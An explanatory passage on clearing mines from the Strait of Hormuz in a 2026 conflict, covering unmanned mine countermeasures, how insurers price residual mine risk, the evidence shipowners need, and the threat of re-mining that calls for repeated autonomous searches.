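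Oman agreed at the start of July to work with the two countries, but new attacks on ships set the mission back within days, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026). In October a French admiral said French drones were aboard Lyme Bay and France's minehunting forces were "ready to go now", according to The National's *French warships ‘ready to go now’ for Gulf deployment, says admiral* (2026). Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands were to add crewed ships once the strait was safe enough.

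Gulf News also cites an answer in the British Parliament that an autonomous mine countermeasures capability was already operating in the region. That could mean training or surveys outside the strait, since the mission still depends on an end to hostilities. The capability has produced no public evidence on detection or false alarms.

The delay shows that unmanned clearance can still expose a crewed ship to attack, a limit that better recognition software would not remove. Lyme Bay's crew stays out of the minefield, but more than 270 sailors deployed with the ship, and an unmanned boat that depends on line-of-sight radio has to stay within a few tens of kilometres of its controllers. In the strait, that puts the ship within range of Iranian missiles. A vehicle that could work for longer without a link would let the ship stay further away, but its operators could not stop it while the link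 was down.

### What shipowners and insurers need to know

Tanker companies decide for themselves whether to use a lane that a navy has declared open. *What to know about the demining and escort mission* (Leicester, 2026) describes the coalition's aim as reassuring crews and insurers as well as removing mines. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Three merchant ships struck as tensions rise in Hormuz strait* (2026) said in March that only a few mines are enough to keep insurers nervous.

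The Financial Times reported that war-risk insurance could cost ten times its pre-war level, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. Spread over a cargo of 2 million barrels, that is $5 a barrel. An insurer has to price the risk it cannot rule out, as well as the risk it thinks most likely:

expected loss per voyage = chance of a strike × value lost

Suppose a mine would destroy a ship and cargo worth $300 million. If the evidence rules out a strike rate above one in 1,300, the insurer needs to allow at most about $230,000 for mines. If the evidence rules out only rates above one in 100, the allowance rises to $3 million, even though the water may be equally safe. Better evidence could therefore lower the price of a voyage without anyone removing another mine, though the premium would still have to cover drones and missiles.

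Shipowners need to know which water a force has searched, when, with what sensor, and how many mines that search would be expected to miss on that seabed. They do not need proof that every mine is gone. Scott Savitz, a naval researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Fortune that some areas still hold mines from the two world wars because clearing them would take so much time and effort. Cooper's video included a map and a diagram, but the published accounts give no estimate of how many mines were missed.

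The source of the evidence also matters, because the US is fighting the war and wants oil to move. Shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times that they were confident about the southern section near Oman, but there was less certainty about the rest of the strait. On 28 August, the day after Cooper's announcement, the British office that warns merchant ships of attacks still showed a mined area on its map. A second search by the coalition could help resolve such differences, particularly if it published its findings, including what it failed to find.

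Iran's minelaying records could provide another kind of evidence. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in August that only Iran knew where the mines were, and Iran and Oman announced plans for a joint clearance project, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says Hormuz mine-free as Iran, Oman agree to clear them* (2026). The records would speed up a search, but searchers could not rely on them to show that other water was safe. The records could be incomplete or deliberately false, and a mine dropped at night from a small boat may not be where its crew thought.

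### How a cleared lane becomes dangerous again

The August declaration described the lanes only at the time it was made, and mines could be laid again afterwards. Iran's Gashti boats, about the size of fishing boats, can each carry two to four mines, and many small craft cross the strait at night. One tanker executive told the Financial Times, "It doesn't take much to put a mine back in." Iran also has small submarines, which are harder to detect than the boats.

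Within days of the announcement, US forces struck two launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire rockets carrying mines. The Institute for the Study of War called the planned launch the first observed attempt in this war to lay mines from the shore. The rockets thought to be involved have a range of about 75 kilometres but place mines less precisely than boats do, so a force would have to search more water after an attack. *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a US aircraft destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat on 29 November before it could lay mines, and that CENTCOM had announced the destruction of a second by 4 December.

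Cooper told Congress in May that US forces had eliminated more than 90 per cent of Iran's mine stock, Janes reports. Outside estimates had put that stock in the low thousands. If Iran had 2,000 mines, a remaining 10 per cent would be 200, more than the highest estimate of how many it had already laid.

Stopping most minelaying attempts is not enough to keep a lane clear for long. If US forces intercept 90 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 per cent. The actual interception rate is unknown because CENTCOM's announcements do not include boats that lay mines unseen, just as a search's count of mines found does not include the mines it missed.

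The remedy is to search again, which unmanned vehicles are well suited to do. Suppose a lane is 4 kilometres wide and 40 long, and each vehicle travels at 1.5 metres a second while imaging a strip 200 metres wide. One vehicle would need about 150 hours to cover the lane, and six about 25, not counting time for turns, overlapping tracks and recharging. Crews on minehunters could do the same work, but they would have to enter the danger area for every search.

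Repeated searches also make recognition easier. The 200 objects from the first clearance are now gone or on record, so software can flag whatever has changed, as it could with a peacetime survey. An enemy could exploit this by placing a mine beside a known piece of debris, where a small navigation error might make the software mistake one for the other. The software should therefore refer a contact to a person if its size, shape or shadow differs from the old record, even when its position matches.
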